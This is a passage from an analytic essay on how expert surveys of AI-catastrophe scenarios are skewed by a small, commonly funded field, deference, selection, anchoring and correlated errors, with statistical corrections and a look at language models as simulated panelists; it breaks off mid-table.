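The most detailed public count found about 1,100 full-time workers in the field in 2025, roughly 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. It lists 68 active technical organisations and 45 in governance, policy and advocacy, with some organisations on both lists. Ten of the technical organisations employ almost half of the technical staff. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* similarly reports that a few dozen people worked full time on the risks in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025.

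The real number could easily be hundreds higher or lower. The count misses academics who work on safety without using that label, and readers noted that it omits several Chinese groups. It also lists one organisation twice, and an employee of a Cambridge institute thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted at the institute worked on relevant subjects. Nobody seems to have published a careful count for 2026. If the technical side kept growing at its average rate of 21% a year, it would have about 750 people now. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

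Most people in the field spend their time testing models, writing policy or running organisations, not comparing theories of catastrophe, so the pool of suitable experts for an elicitation is smaller than the field.

The field's money comes from even fewer places. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $409 million in 2025, roughly 72% of the total for the funders with a 2025 figure. Its expected $1 billion for 2026 is about 54% of that year's total, although the $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. Many of the figures are estimates, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

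Some of the smaller funders share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is paying the rest. Both men also give through Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme whose evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares.

A funder can make the experts in a field more alike in their views without changing anyone's mind. If grantmakers find takeover more plausible than war, they will support more people who study takeover, and an organiser looking for experts a few years later will find more of those people. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

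### The same texts and the same trusted people

The five named scenarios in the 2020 survey came from the work of four authors. The form referred respondents to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Dafoe's research agenda, and a 2016 article on misuse by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Karnofsky all worked at organisations whose staff received the survey. The organisers noted that most of the newer scenarios existed only as blog posts, which were less detailed than a book and had not been peer reviewed. Respondents who wanted to examine one of these scenarios had much the same few pages to read, so most of them probably missed anything the author had overlooked.

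People outside the field have often read little of its literature, and most participants in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". But a panel made up only of people who know the literature will share its vocabulary and probably some of its blind spots.

People also borrow conclusions directly. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022), one of the organisers of the 2020 survey, suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent opinions when all of them came from the same ten or so people.

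That October, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the field's discussion takes place, answered a survey on whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report on the subject, at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. The organisers thought that some of these people's views rested on similar assumptions, so they also tried grouping Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together, which reduces the five leading names to three clusters.

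This survey probably understates deference. Respondents may have liked to think they had their own views, and one commenter suggested that this could distort even anonymous answers. Some of the people named less often may also have deferred to those named more often. Another reader admitted that even what seemed to be a personal view relied heavily on the dates given by Cotra and Kokotajlo. However, the respondents were volunteers, and the organisers asked whom they deferred to but not how much.

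The survey was also about timelines, so it can't show whom people follow on theories of catastrophe. Deference might be stronger on those theories, because nobody has a detailed numerical model of them that a newcomer could check. The 2020 answers varied widely, which they would not have done if everyone had followed the same leader. But people could still have followed several leaders who disagreed, in which case the 75 answers would contain the independent judgement of far fewer people.

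### Joining the field

Even people who think for themselves can make the same error when only those who reach a certain conclusion join the field. Suppose 200 people read an argument for AI takeover and each judges it alone. Half put the risk at 5% and half at 15%. Only the second group considers the risk high enough to make a career of studying it. An organiser who later surveys the field will find complete agreement on 15%, although the average of all 200 readers was 10%.

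The respondents to the 2020 survey had chosen careers in AI safety or governance, so, as *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes, they were already concerned about AI. A survey of a wider group between 2012 and 2014 shows a similar pattern. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative subjects put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for ordinary technical researchers. The survey can't show whether the first group understood the problem better or took up those subjects because they already found the danger plausible.

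Many recruits also arrive by the same route. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a particular training course, event or similar project as one of the main influences on their choice of path, according to 80,000 Hours. BlueDot Impact has taught more than 7,000 people about AI safety, and it counts nearly 1,000 of them as now working full-time in the field. That would be almost everyone in a field of 1,100, so either the field is much larger or BlueDot uses a broader definition of a job in it. Even if the true number were half that, a large share of the field would have taken introductory courses from one provider. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years.

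Selection may favour some theories over others. Early recruits had few theories besides rapid takeover, so if they kept their first opinion, a panel of veterans would overrate takeover. But most of the 2020 respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year, so people do move away from the theory that drew them to the field.

Occupation also seems to matter. In the 2020 survey, policy staff leaned slightly towards war and misuse, and technical staff towards failures of alignment. Their work may have taught them to notice different dangers, or people who feared war may have gone into policy. But the difference was only about 5 percentage points. If the two groups were equally large, each group's average would be 2.5 points from the overall average, whereas individual answers were typically 9 to 18 points from it. Most of the disagreement must therefore have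 been between people in the same line of work.

### Invitations and replies

Organisers narrow the pool further when they choose whom to invite. The 2020 organisers drew up their own list of prominent researchers. Field sent the survey to about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and most of the AI safety researchers who took part came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks, compared with 3.57 for participants in industry. But only about ten safety researchers answered, so the gap may reflect the views of ERA:AI fellows as much as those of safety researchers in general.

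The 2022 forecasting tournament had a similar problem. According to its report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted work on AI risk for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the difference between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from their communities rather than their expertise.

Invited people then decide whether to answer. In 2020, 60 of the 135 invited researchers did not. Suppose those who replied gave "Superintelligence" a mean of 16%. If the other 60 had replied and averaged 5%, the mean for the whole list would have been about 11%. If they had averaged 30%, it would have been about 22%. Either result would have changed the near tie between the named scenarios.

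AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that non-response had little effect on the main result of its 2023 survey of AI researchers, although only 15% of those contacted took part. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same median as the whole sample. If worried people had raised the overall median by responding more often, the median among those who had thought little about the subject should have been lower.

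This is a good defence of that median, but a survey about theories can't use it, because the organisers would have to remove everyone who had thought hard about the subject, the people they want to hear from. They also can't easily hide the topic from invitees who know them personally. They could still ask people who decline one quick question, such as which theory they find most likely, and compare their answers with the participants' answers.

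### Earlier estimates as anchors

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Critics of the 2022 tournament think this happened to its participants. Their background material, which the tournament's report reproduces, included seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, 0.05% and "0 to 10%".

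The AI experts' median of 3% for extinction is fairly close to the most common number on the list. But the superforecasters had the same material and gave a far lower median, so the list can't have strongly influenced everyone. One critic suggested that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, but they may instead have disbelieved the earlier estimates. The experts had probably seen those estimates long before the tournament. To measure the list's effect, the organisers would have needed a randomly chosen group that didn't see it.

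Participants' recollections suggest that the material mattered in other ways too. One, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and didn't want to exceed it. Another recalled that perhaps one in eight people in his or her group had reused Carlsmith's model with their own numbers. Anyone who did that also copied the model's omissions, such as misuse, even if they disagreed with every number in it.

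Published figures don't always pull answers together. Carlsmith's reviewers had read his report before they gave their own probabilities, and they still disagreed enormously.

### When one survey shapes the next

The organisers of the 2020 survey expected leading researchers' views to influence the wider community, and gave this as a reason for publishing the full range of opinion. Publishing it probably helps newcomers, who might otherwise hear only from the most vocal researchers. But newcomers who read the results may later answer a similar survey, and their answers may not be independent of the earlier ones.

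Suppose the first survey reports 50% for misaligned AI, and the experts in each of the next two surveys would average 30% if they had not seen any earlier results. If they give equal weight to the latest published figure and their own judgement, the second survey will report 40% and the third 35%. An early error therefore shrinks with each survey, but it can still influence several of them.

The spread of answers also narrows. An expert whose own estimate was 10% will now say 30%, and one whose own estimate was 50% will still say 50%, so a gap of 40 points becomes a gap of 20. Readers may conclude that the field is converging when nobody has found new evidence. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking respondents which earlier results they remember and by collecting their first answers before showing them any figures.

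### Anonymity among colleagues

In a small field, readers can sometimes guess who gave an anonymous answer, so anonymity may not free experts to disagree with their employers and friends. The 2020 survey had 75 respondents from 12 named organisations and some independent researchers, an average of about six people per organisation. If the organisers had published results by organisation and type of work, some groups would have contained only one or two people. A written comment can also identify its author, especially if that person has defended the same unusual scenario in public.

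Experts who think colleagues will recognise them have a reason to give the answer those colleagues expect, or to leave out a scenario that sounds foolish. The 2020 organisers promised to keep individual answers private, which protected respondents but ruled out any outside check. A compromise is to publish each person's full set of probabilities without their employer or job, and to publish the comments separately in random order. Colleagues could still recognise someone known for giving one theory 90%.

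Anonymity also doesn't prevent much of the dependence among experts. It can stop them from copying one another during the exercise, but it can't remove the influence of what they read and heard beforehand.

### Experiments on social influence

Laboratory studies have produced conflicting results on whether seeing other people's estimates makes a group less accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them questions about geography and crime in Switzerland. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw no estimates, the group's average estimate, or everyone's estimates, depending on the condition.

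After students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the groups' combined estimates did not become noticeably more accurate. An outsider who judged such a group by its agreement and confidence would therefore trust it too much. The psychologist Simon Farrell replied the same year that individual students had become more accurate on average, which matters if one wants advice from a single person.

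Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more favourable result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), an online experiment with 1,360 people. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' estimates. These groups' average estimates became more accurate, because people whose first answers were good tended to revise them less. For example, if the right answer is 100 and two people say 100 and 40, their average is 70. If the first person moves a tenth of the way towards the second's answer, and the second moves halfway towards the first's, they say 94 and 70, which average 82.

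In other groups, one central person was connected to everybody else. The group's average moved towards that person's opinion, whether or not it was correct. If the central person says 40 and ten others say 100, the average is about 95. If the ten move halfway towards 40 while the central person stays there, the average drops to about 67.

The deference survey suggests that the AI safety field has several central people, so it lies between these two arrangements. The more hopeful result also depends on better-informed people holding their opinions more firmly. That is plausible for questions about everyday quantities, where people often have some idea of how much they know, but less so for theories of AI catastrophe. In both experiments, participants also gave their first answers before seeing anyone else's, and an organiser can't get such answers from people who have been reading one another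 for ten years.

### The case for deference

Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible. Suppose a newcomer's estimates are typically wrong by 20 percentage points and a leading researcher's by 10, and that their errors are unrelated. The newcomer does best by giving the leader's estimate 80% of the weight and their own 20%, which reduces their typical error from 20 points to about 9. But many newcomers may do the same, and then the leader's mistakes affect all their answers.

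Experts can also agree because they share good evidence. Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer partly because they have read the same studies, and this doesn't make their agreement less trustworthy. If most AI experts came to favour one theory after the same well-designed experiment, their agreement would deserve respect even though their opinions were far from independent.

It is harder to tell who is better informed about theories of AI catastrophe, because no record of past AI catastrophes shows whose explanations were right. People may therefore follow whoever writes most clearly or has the most prestigious job. Deference can also be circular, with experts deferring to one another. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants said that one of the things that could change their minds was seeing their peers change theirs.

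Deference does less harm if people say when they are deferring. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives examples, such as someone who says they simply follow Cotra because she seems to have thought most about the question. It also points out that groups with different assumptions can each do serious work, which might not happen if everybody adopted the average view. People running an elicitation could similarly ask each expert how much of an answer rests on arguments they have checked themselves, and whose judgement they rely on for the rest.

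## What dependence costs and how to correct for it

When experts' errors tend to go the same way, averaging more of their answers soon stops helping. Suppose n experts estimate the same number, such as the probability that war would be the explanation of an AI catastrophe. Their errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they all have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two experts' errors have the same correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the n answers then has this variance:

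σ² × (n + n(n − 1)r) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

In the first expression, n counts the experts' own errors and n(n − 1) counts the pairs of experts, each pair twice. An average of k independent experts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of experts, meaning the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the actual panel:

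k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 75 experts, the number who answered the 2020 survey, and a correlation r of 0.3, k is 75/23.2, or about 3.2. However large the panel is, k stays below 1/r, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 75 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 75 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.65 | 1.7 |

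If a typical expert is wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of 75 independent experts will typically be wrong by about 2 points. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 75 will be wrong by about 11 points, and the average of ten by about 12. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 will typically give a more accurate average than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, so an organiser usually gains more from finding experts whose errors are less correlated than from adding similar ones.

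The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). The paper concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables, and found that the limits on what dependent sources can offer tend to be "remarkably low". Real panels don't meet the assumptions exactly. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, some experts are more accurate than others, and some pairs have more in common than others. If only the correlations differ, the formula still works for a plain average, with the mean correlation in place of r. In more complicated cases, Jacobs's *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995) showed that one can sometimes calculate only a lower and an upper bound on the effective number.

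A correlation of 0.3 would be low compared with some other fields. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In one study, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly sales of advertising pages, and the correlation between their forecasts averaged 0.60. By the formula, the 13 were worth about 1.6 independent experts. But the formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, and the correlation between their forecasts can overstate it, because two good forecasters also agree when both are right.

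### Why nobody can measure the correlation

To measure how correlated experts' errors are, a researcher compares their answers with the truth on many questions and checks whether they miss in the same direction. Nobody knows the truth about rival theories of AI catastrophe, so researchers can't make this comparison for them. The spread of the answers can't reveal the correlation either, because any error the experts all share shifts every answer to a question equally, and the answers differ only because of each expert's individual error.

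The same spread of answers can therefore accompany very different errors in their average. If 75 answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is typically wrong by about 5 points when the correlation between errors is 0.1, 15 points when it is 0.5, and 30 points when it is 0.8.

The wide disagreement in the 2020 survey does not prove that the respondents were independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's judgment is a weighted combination of pieces of evidence plus random noise, and more noise lowers the correlation between experts' judgments. If the noise varies as much as the part based on evidence, the judgments of two experts who weigh the same evidence identically have a correlation of only 0.5. Averaging many such judgments removes the noise but keeps any error that comes from the shared evidence. Some of the disagreement in 2020 was probably noise of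 this kind, given how unsure the respondents were.

In the model, experts who rely on different sources can also agree closely if those sources support the same conclusion. If a book and a blog post share an assumption, an expert who trusts the book and another who trusts the post provide little more evidence than either would alone.

An organiser could estimate the correlation from the seed questions in Cooke's method, which have known answers. But experts who make the same mistakes about AI benchmarks need not make the same mistakes about war. The organiser could also ask people to judge the correlation directly. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found in experiments that direct judgements of correlations varied less than figures derived by other methods, and that averaging several methods could improve the result. Experience with the variables helped somewhat,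 but nobody has experience of how accurate experts are about AI catastrophes. Reporting the pooled answer for several values of r, with a margin of error for each, is more honest.

### Shared bias

A shared bias differs from correlated error in that it always leans the same way. Correlated error may make a panel overrate war on one question and underrate it on the next. A panel with a bias towards high risk, perhaps because only worried people joined the field, will overestimate the risk again and again. If the bias is b, the expected squared error of the average answer is:

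b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With 75 experts, a typical individual error of 20 points apart from the bias, and a correlation of 0.3, the second term is about 124. A bias of 10 points adds 100, which makes the typical error of the average 15 points. If the experts were independent, that error would fall to just over 10 points. Adding more similar respondents could not bring it below 10, because they would all have the same bias. The effective number of experts does not account for bias, so a panel with a high effective number can still be badly wrong.

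A track record can reveal a bias. If a panel's answers have been ten points too high on dozens of earlier questions, the organiser can subtract ten points from its next answer. The organiser can't subtract correlated error this way, because its direction isn't known in advance. On a single question with no known answer, nobody can distinguish bias from correlated error.

### Theories that everybody misses

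Averaging can't reveal a theory that every expert on a panel has missed. A larger panel is more likely to include someone who has thought of a given theory, provided that its members think independently. If each has a 5% chance of thinking of it, the chance that 75 independent experts all miss it is 0.95⁷⁵, or about 2%. But if the 75 fall into three groups, and the members of each group have read the same things and either all think of the theory or all miss it, the chance that the whole panel misses it is 0.95³, or about 86%.

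Omissions also distort the figures for the theories on the list. Jackson and colleagues report the view from their workshop that models built on selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Conditional probabilities are usually distorted in the opposite direction, because they must total 100% whatever the list leaves out. Unless the experts assign enough probability to "other", the named theories look more likely than they are.

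### Pushing an average towards 0 or 1

Some forecasters correct a pooled probability by extremising it, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of why this can help. Two people forecast the next toss of a coin and start with no idea how biased it is. Each sees one toss come up heads and now gives heads a probability of 2/3. That is also the right pooled probability if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, the pair has seen two heads in two tosses and the right probability is 3/4. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 2/3 in either case, which amounts to assuming that the second person's evidence repeats the first person's.

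The usual correction raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. In the example, the pooled odds are 2 to 1, and a power of about 1.6 raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%, which is correct if the people saw different tosses. If they saw the same toss, the correction counts that toss twice and makes the forecast too confident.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) works out the general case. When forecasters have identical information, the best rule is to average their forecasts without adjusting the result. As their information overlaps less, the best rule gradually approaches something like a vote, which gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

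*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that extremising has a good record on real forecasts, and describes a logarithmic pool followed by extremising as a state-of-the-art method. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the analyst can freely choose the power used to extremise. Analysts of geopolitical forecasts can look for the power that would have worked best on past questions, but there are no past questions for theories of AI catastrophe. An organiser could therefore pick a power that gives almost any degree of confidence.

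Averages can also be too moderate even when experts share all their evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that someone whose real opinion is 2% has little room to err downwards but plenty to err upwards, so random error pushes the average towards 50%. Medians don't have this problem, so it isn't a reason to extremise them.

*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that making a forecast more extreme should mean moving it away from the base rate (how often such events normally happen), not away from 50%. On several public data sets, its method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when forecasters were on both sides of the base rate.

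AI catastrophes have no base rate, so an organiser might instead move the answers away from an equal split by raising each theory's pooled probability to the power d and rescaling. With d = 2, probabilities of 50% for takeover, 30% for war and 20% for misuse become 66%, 24% and 11%. But if the organiser had split takeover into two theories with 25% each, their combined probability would fall to 49%. The correction can therefore raise or lower the probability of takeover depending on how the organiser drew up the list.

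Since AI risk experts mostly rely on the same published arguments, the safest choice is not to extremise. The case for extremising would be stronger if panel members held separate evidence, for instance if one had seen unpublished safety tests at an AI company and another knew in detail how military warning systems fail.

### Ways to get more independent answers

The easiest remedy is to collect everyone's answers before any discussion, as the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol do. Keeping those answers preserves a record of the initial disagreement. Among the Zurich students, disagreement shrank once they saw one another's estimates. This remedy requires no extra experts, but it can't remove the influence of what the experts had all read beforehand.

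An organiser can ask experts which texts and people their answers rest on. This takes only a few more minutes, and the 2022 survey on AI timelines showed that people are willing to say. The form could also ask what each expert would have answered without those sources. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking these questions makes the pooled answer more accurate, and experts may not know where their opinions came from. But without this information, an organiser can only guess which experts share sources.

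The organiser can group respondents by source, average the probabilities within each group, and then average the group results. Imagine that 50 respondents mainly follow one author and put the probability of AI takeover at 60% on average, 15 follow another and put it at 30%, and ten follow a third and put it at 20%. The plain average is 49%, and the average of the three groups is 37%. If errors have a correlation of 0.9 within groups and none between them, the plain average is as informative as 2.2 independent experts, and the average of the groups is as informative as 3.3.

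If the largest group is large because the author its members follow had the best arguments, grouping reduces the influence of the people most likely to be right. The groups may also overlap, because most experts have several sources. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* offers a more exact method that builds the dependence into the pooling formula, but somebody has to supply the correlations. When there are no known outcomes to test the averages against, an organiser should report both the plain average and the grouped one.

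Outsiders can add more than their accuracy alone would suggest. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 analysis in which Robin Hogarth found that new experts are more valuable if they lower the average correlation in the group than if they are the most accurate available. A later study confirmed the main predictions of his model, even where some of its assumptions failed.

If ten insiders are each typically wrong by 10 points, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, their average is typically wrong by 7.42 points. Adding an eleventh insider reduces this to 7.39. Adding instead an outsider who is typically wrong by 15 points, but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, reduces it to 6.88, even when everyone is weighted equally.

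Useful outsiders might include historians of great-power war, political scientists who study how dictatorships last, and engineers who investigate accidents. They would know more than AI researchers about some of the causal claims in theories of AI catastrophe. The organiser would have to brief them on AI. The briefing should describe what AI systems can do and leave out published estimates of the risk, because a briefing drawn from the field's usual texts would reintroduce the dependence. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that people who know both a risk domain and AI are rarer than domain experts. They considered superforecasters a partial substitute but weren't sure that forecasting skill would extend to new and highly technical subjects.

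### Asking experts to predict one another

Other methods try to separate shared from private knowledge by asking people to predict what the rest will say. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed one in 2017. It picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted. For example, most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly say yes, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more popular than the crowd predicted, so the method picks it. Over a range of questions with known answers, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

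In a survey, each expert would name the theory they think most likely and predict what share of colleagues would name each one. If 30% named gradual disempowerment but the average prediction was 15%, its supporters might know something that the others don't. They might also just keep quiet about an unfashionable opinion, in which case the gap would show only that people misjudge what their colleagues think.

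The method also needs more experts than the field has. With 75 respondents, a share of 30% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 5-point gap between the actual and predicted shares could easily be due to chance. Halving that error would take 300 respondents, more than twice as many as the 2020 organisers invited.

Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a method for numerical estimates in 2019, which they call pivoting. Each person gives their own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. Imagine that all the experts have read a report that supports 60% for takeover, while each also has some private evidence, and that all the private evidence together would support 20%. If they give both equal weight, their own estimates average 40%. When they predict one another, they know that everybody has read the report but can't see the others' private evidence, so their predictions lean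 further towards the report and average 50%. The simplest form of pivoting moves the average away from the prediction by the size of the gap:

40% + (40% − 50%) = 30%

In the example, this removes half of the report's excess influence. In three experiments, Palley and Soll found that simple pivoting could do significantly better than the plain average.

Pivoting works with fewer people than the surprisingly popular method, but it needs experts who have private evidence. If everyone has read the same few essays and knows nothing else, their predictions will match their estimates, and the formula will return the plain average with all its errors. Experts who remember the 2020 results may also predict those figures without thinking about their colleagues' evidence. Neither method can recover a theory that nobody on the panel has thought of.

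### Language models as additional experts

Because human experts are few and expensive, some researchers have tried using AI language models as panel members. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave the same model five roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst. These simulated experts then took part in a Delphi exercise, and another instance of the model summarised their answers between rounds.

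Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on quantities with known values, the success rates of AI systems on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked language models to estimate it in a single round. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the estimates became nearly useless, so the models had been relying on relevant information and not just on patterns in the numbers.

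The simulated panels also came fairly close to human ones. In the earlier trial on a single stage of a cyberattack, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. In the ransomware study, the models matched the human medians well for probabilities but less well for open-ended quantities such as the number of criminal groups. The models diverged most on distant forecasts, such as sea-level rise in 2300 under strong warming, where one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

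These results support using language models to estimate narrow quantities when given a good briefing, as Lorenz and Fritz recommend. They give much weaker support for using the models to judge theories of catastrophe, which are distant, open-ended and impossible to check.

The five roles also added little independence. On the ransomware questions, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An organiser would therefore get more variety by using several models and keeping their first answers. The models' stated ranges are still a poor guide to their uncertainty, since they contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases.

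Kauk (2026) surveyed far more models in a November study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question about the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment that the 2023 survey asked AI researchers.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
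| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely primary cause from four options, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI. Competitive pressure received 10%, organisational failures 1% and malicious use almost nothing. The 88% is a share of first choices, while the median respondent's 50% for misaligned AI in 2020 was a probability, so the higher figure doesn't show stronger support. If every model gave loss of control a probability of 40% and each of the other causes 20%, 100% of the answers would name loss of control. The list also had no "other" option, and its description of competitive pressure covered both automated warfare and a growing dependence on AI, which belong to separate theories, war and gradual disempowerment.

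Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Newer models also agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released from March 2026 onwards and 5.5 for earlier ones. One possible reason is that newer models share more training data. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.8, all 241 models together would provide only as much information as 1.25 independent experts. Adding more models would not remove a bias that comes from the published literature.

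Some of Kauk's results don't look like simple repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But price is a rough measure of ability, and a more capable model may also reproduce the literature more faithfully. Kauk suggests checking whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave the published ones out of the training data. That would be a fairer test of independence, though the data would still contain the arguments behind those estimates.

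For now, language models are more useful for checking a questionnaire than for answering it. In the ransomware study, both models gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. Their written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the payment by the chance that a victim pays, because the instructions were ambiguous. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, reran it and got figures much closer to the human ones. An organiser could use simulated answers in the same way to look for overlapping theories before sending out the questionnaire.

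Language models may also make the human experts less independent. Respondents who consult one before answering are likely to read much the same reply, that the risk of catastrophe is around 10% and the main cause is loss of control. Organisers can ask respondents not to consult a model before giving their first answer, and to report it if they did.

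## Whether the exercises improve discussion

The organisers of the 2020 survey wanted to help researchers decide which scenarios to study next, and to "facilitate discourse and understanding within the AI safety and governance community". An exercise could do this by showing researchers that their field has no shared view of the danger, or by drawing research towards neglected theories. It could also identify the questions on which a dispute depends, or record people's views so that later changes can be tracked. Each benefit needs its own evidence, because an exercise can achieve one without the others.

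### What followed from the 2020 survey

The survey did show that researchers had no shared picture. Most of them did not fear a sudden takeover by one system, though someone who had read only the best-known books might have supposed they did. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a similar use for forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People rarely state the beliefs they start from, but a published set of probabilities lets them say whether they are more or less worried than the experts, and what they think the experts missed.

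But readers learned much more from the survey about how far respondents disagreed than about why. A summary posted with the results cited the disagreement as another reason not to trust an earlier survey of the overall risk. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether war is a more likely cause of catastrophe than takeover.

The evidence that the survey changed what people study is weak. Its organisers argued that the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" deserved more detailed work, and detailed accounts of other dangers did appear later, including Critch and Russell's taxonomy in 2023 and Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment in 2025. However, interest was already growing. Stories of failure by Critch and Christiano and a collection of stories from AI Impacts had appeared shortly before the organisers published their results, so the results could not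 have prompted them. To show an effect, someone would have to ask later authors why they chose their subjects.

The 2022 forecasting tournament has a more direct claim to influence. Its participants expected AI systems to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects depended little on progress on those benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that these findings helped inspire Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that the public invitation cites the tournament. If so, the tournament redirected some research money towards measuring AI, though not towards any theory of catastrophe.

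### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The tournament failed to bring participants closer to agreement, which led to the most thorough attempt to locate cruxes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent long enough on AI to understand the subject.

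In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on relevant subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested them. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

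These were the two groups' median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, first answer | 0.10% | 25% |
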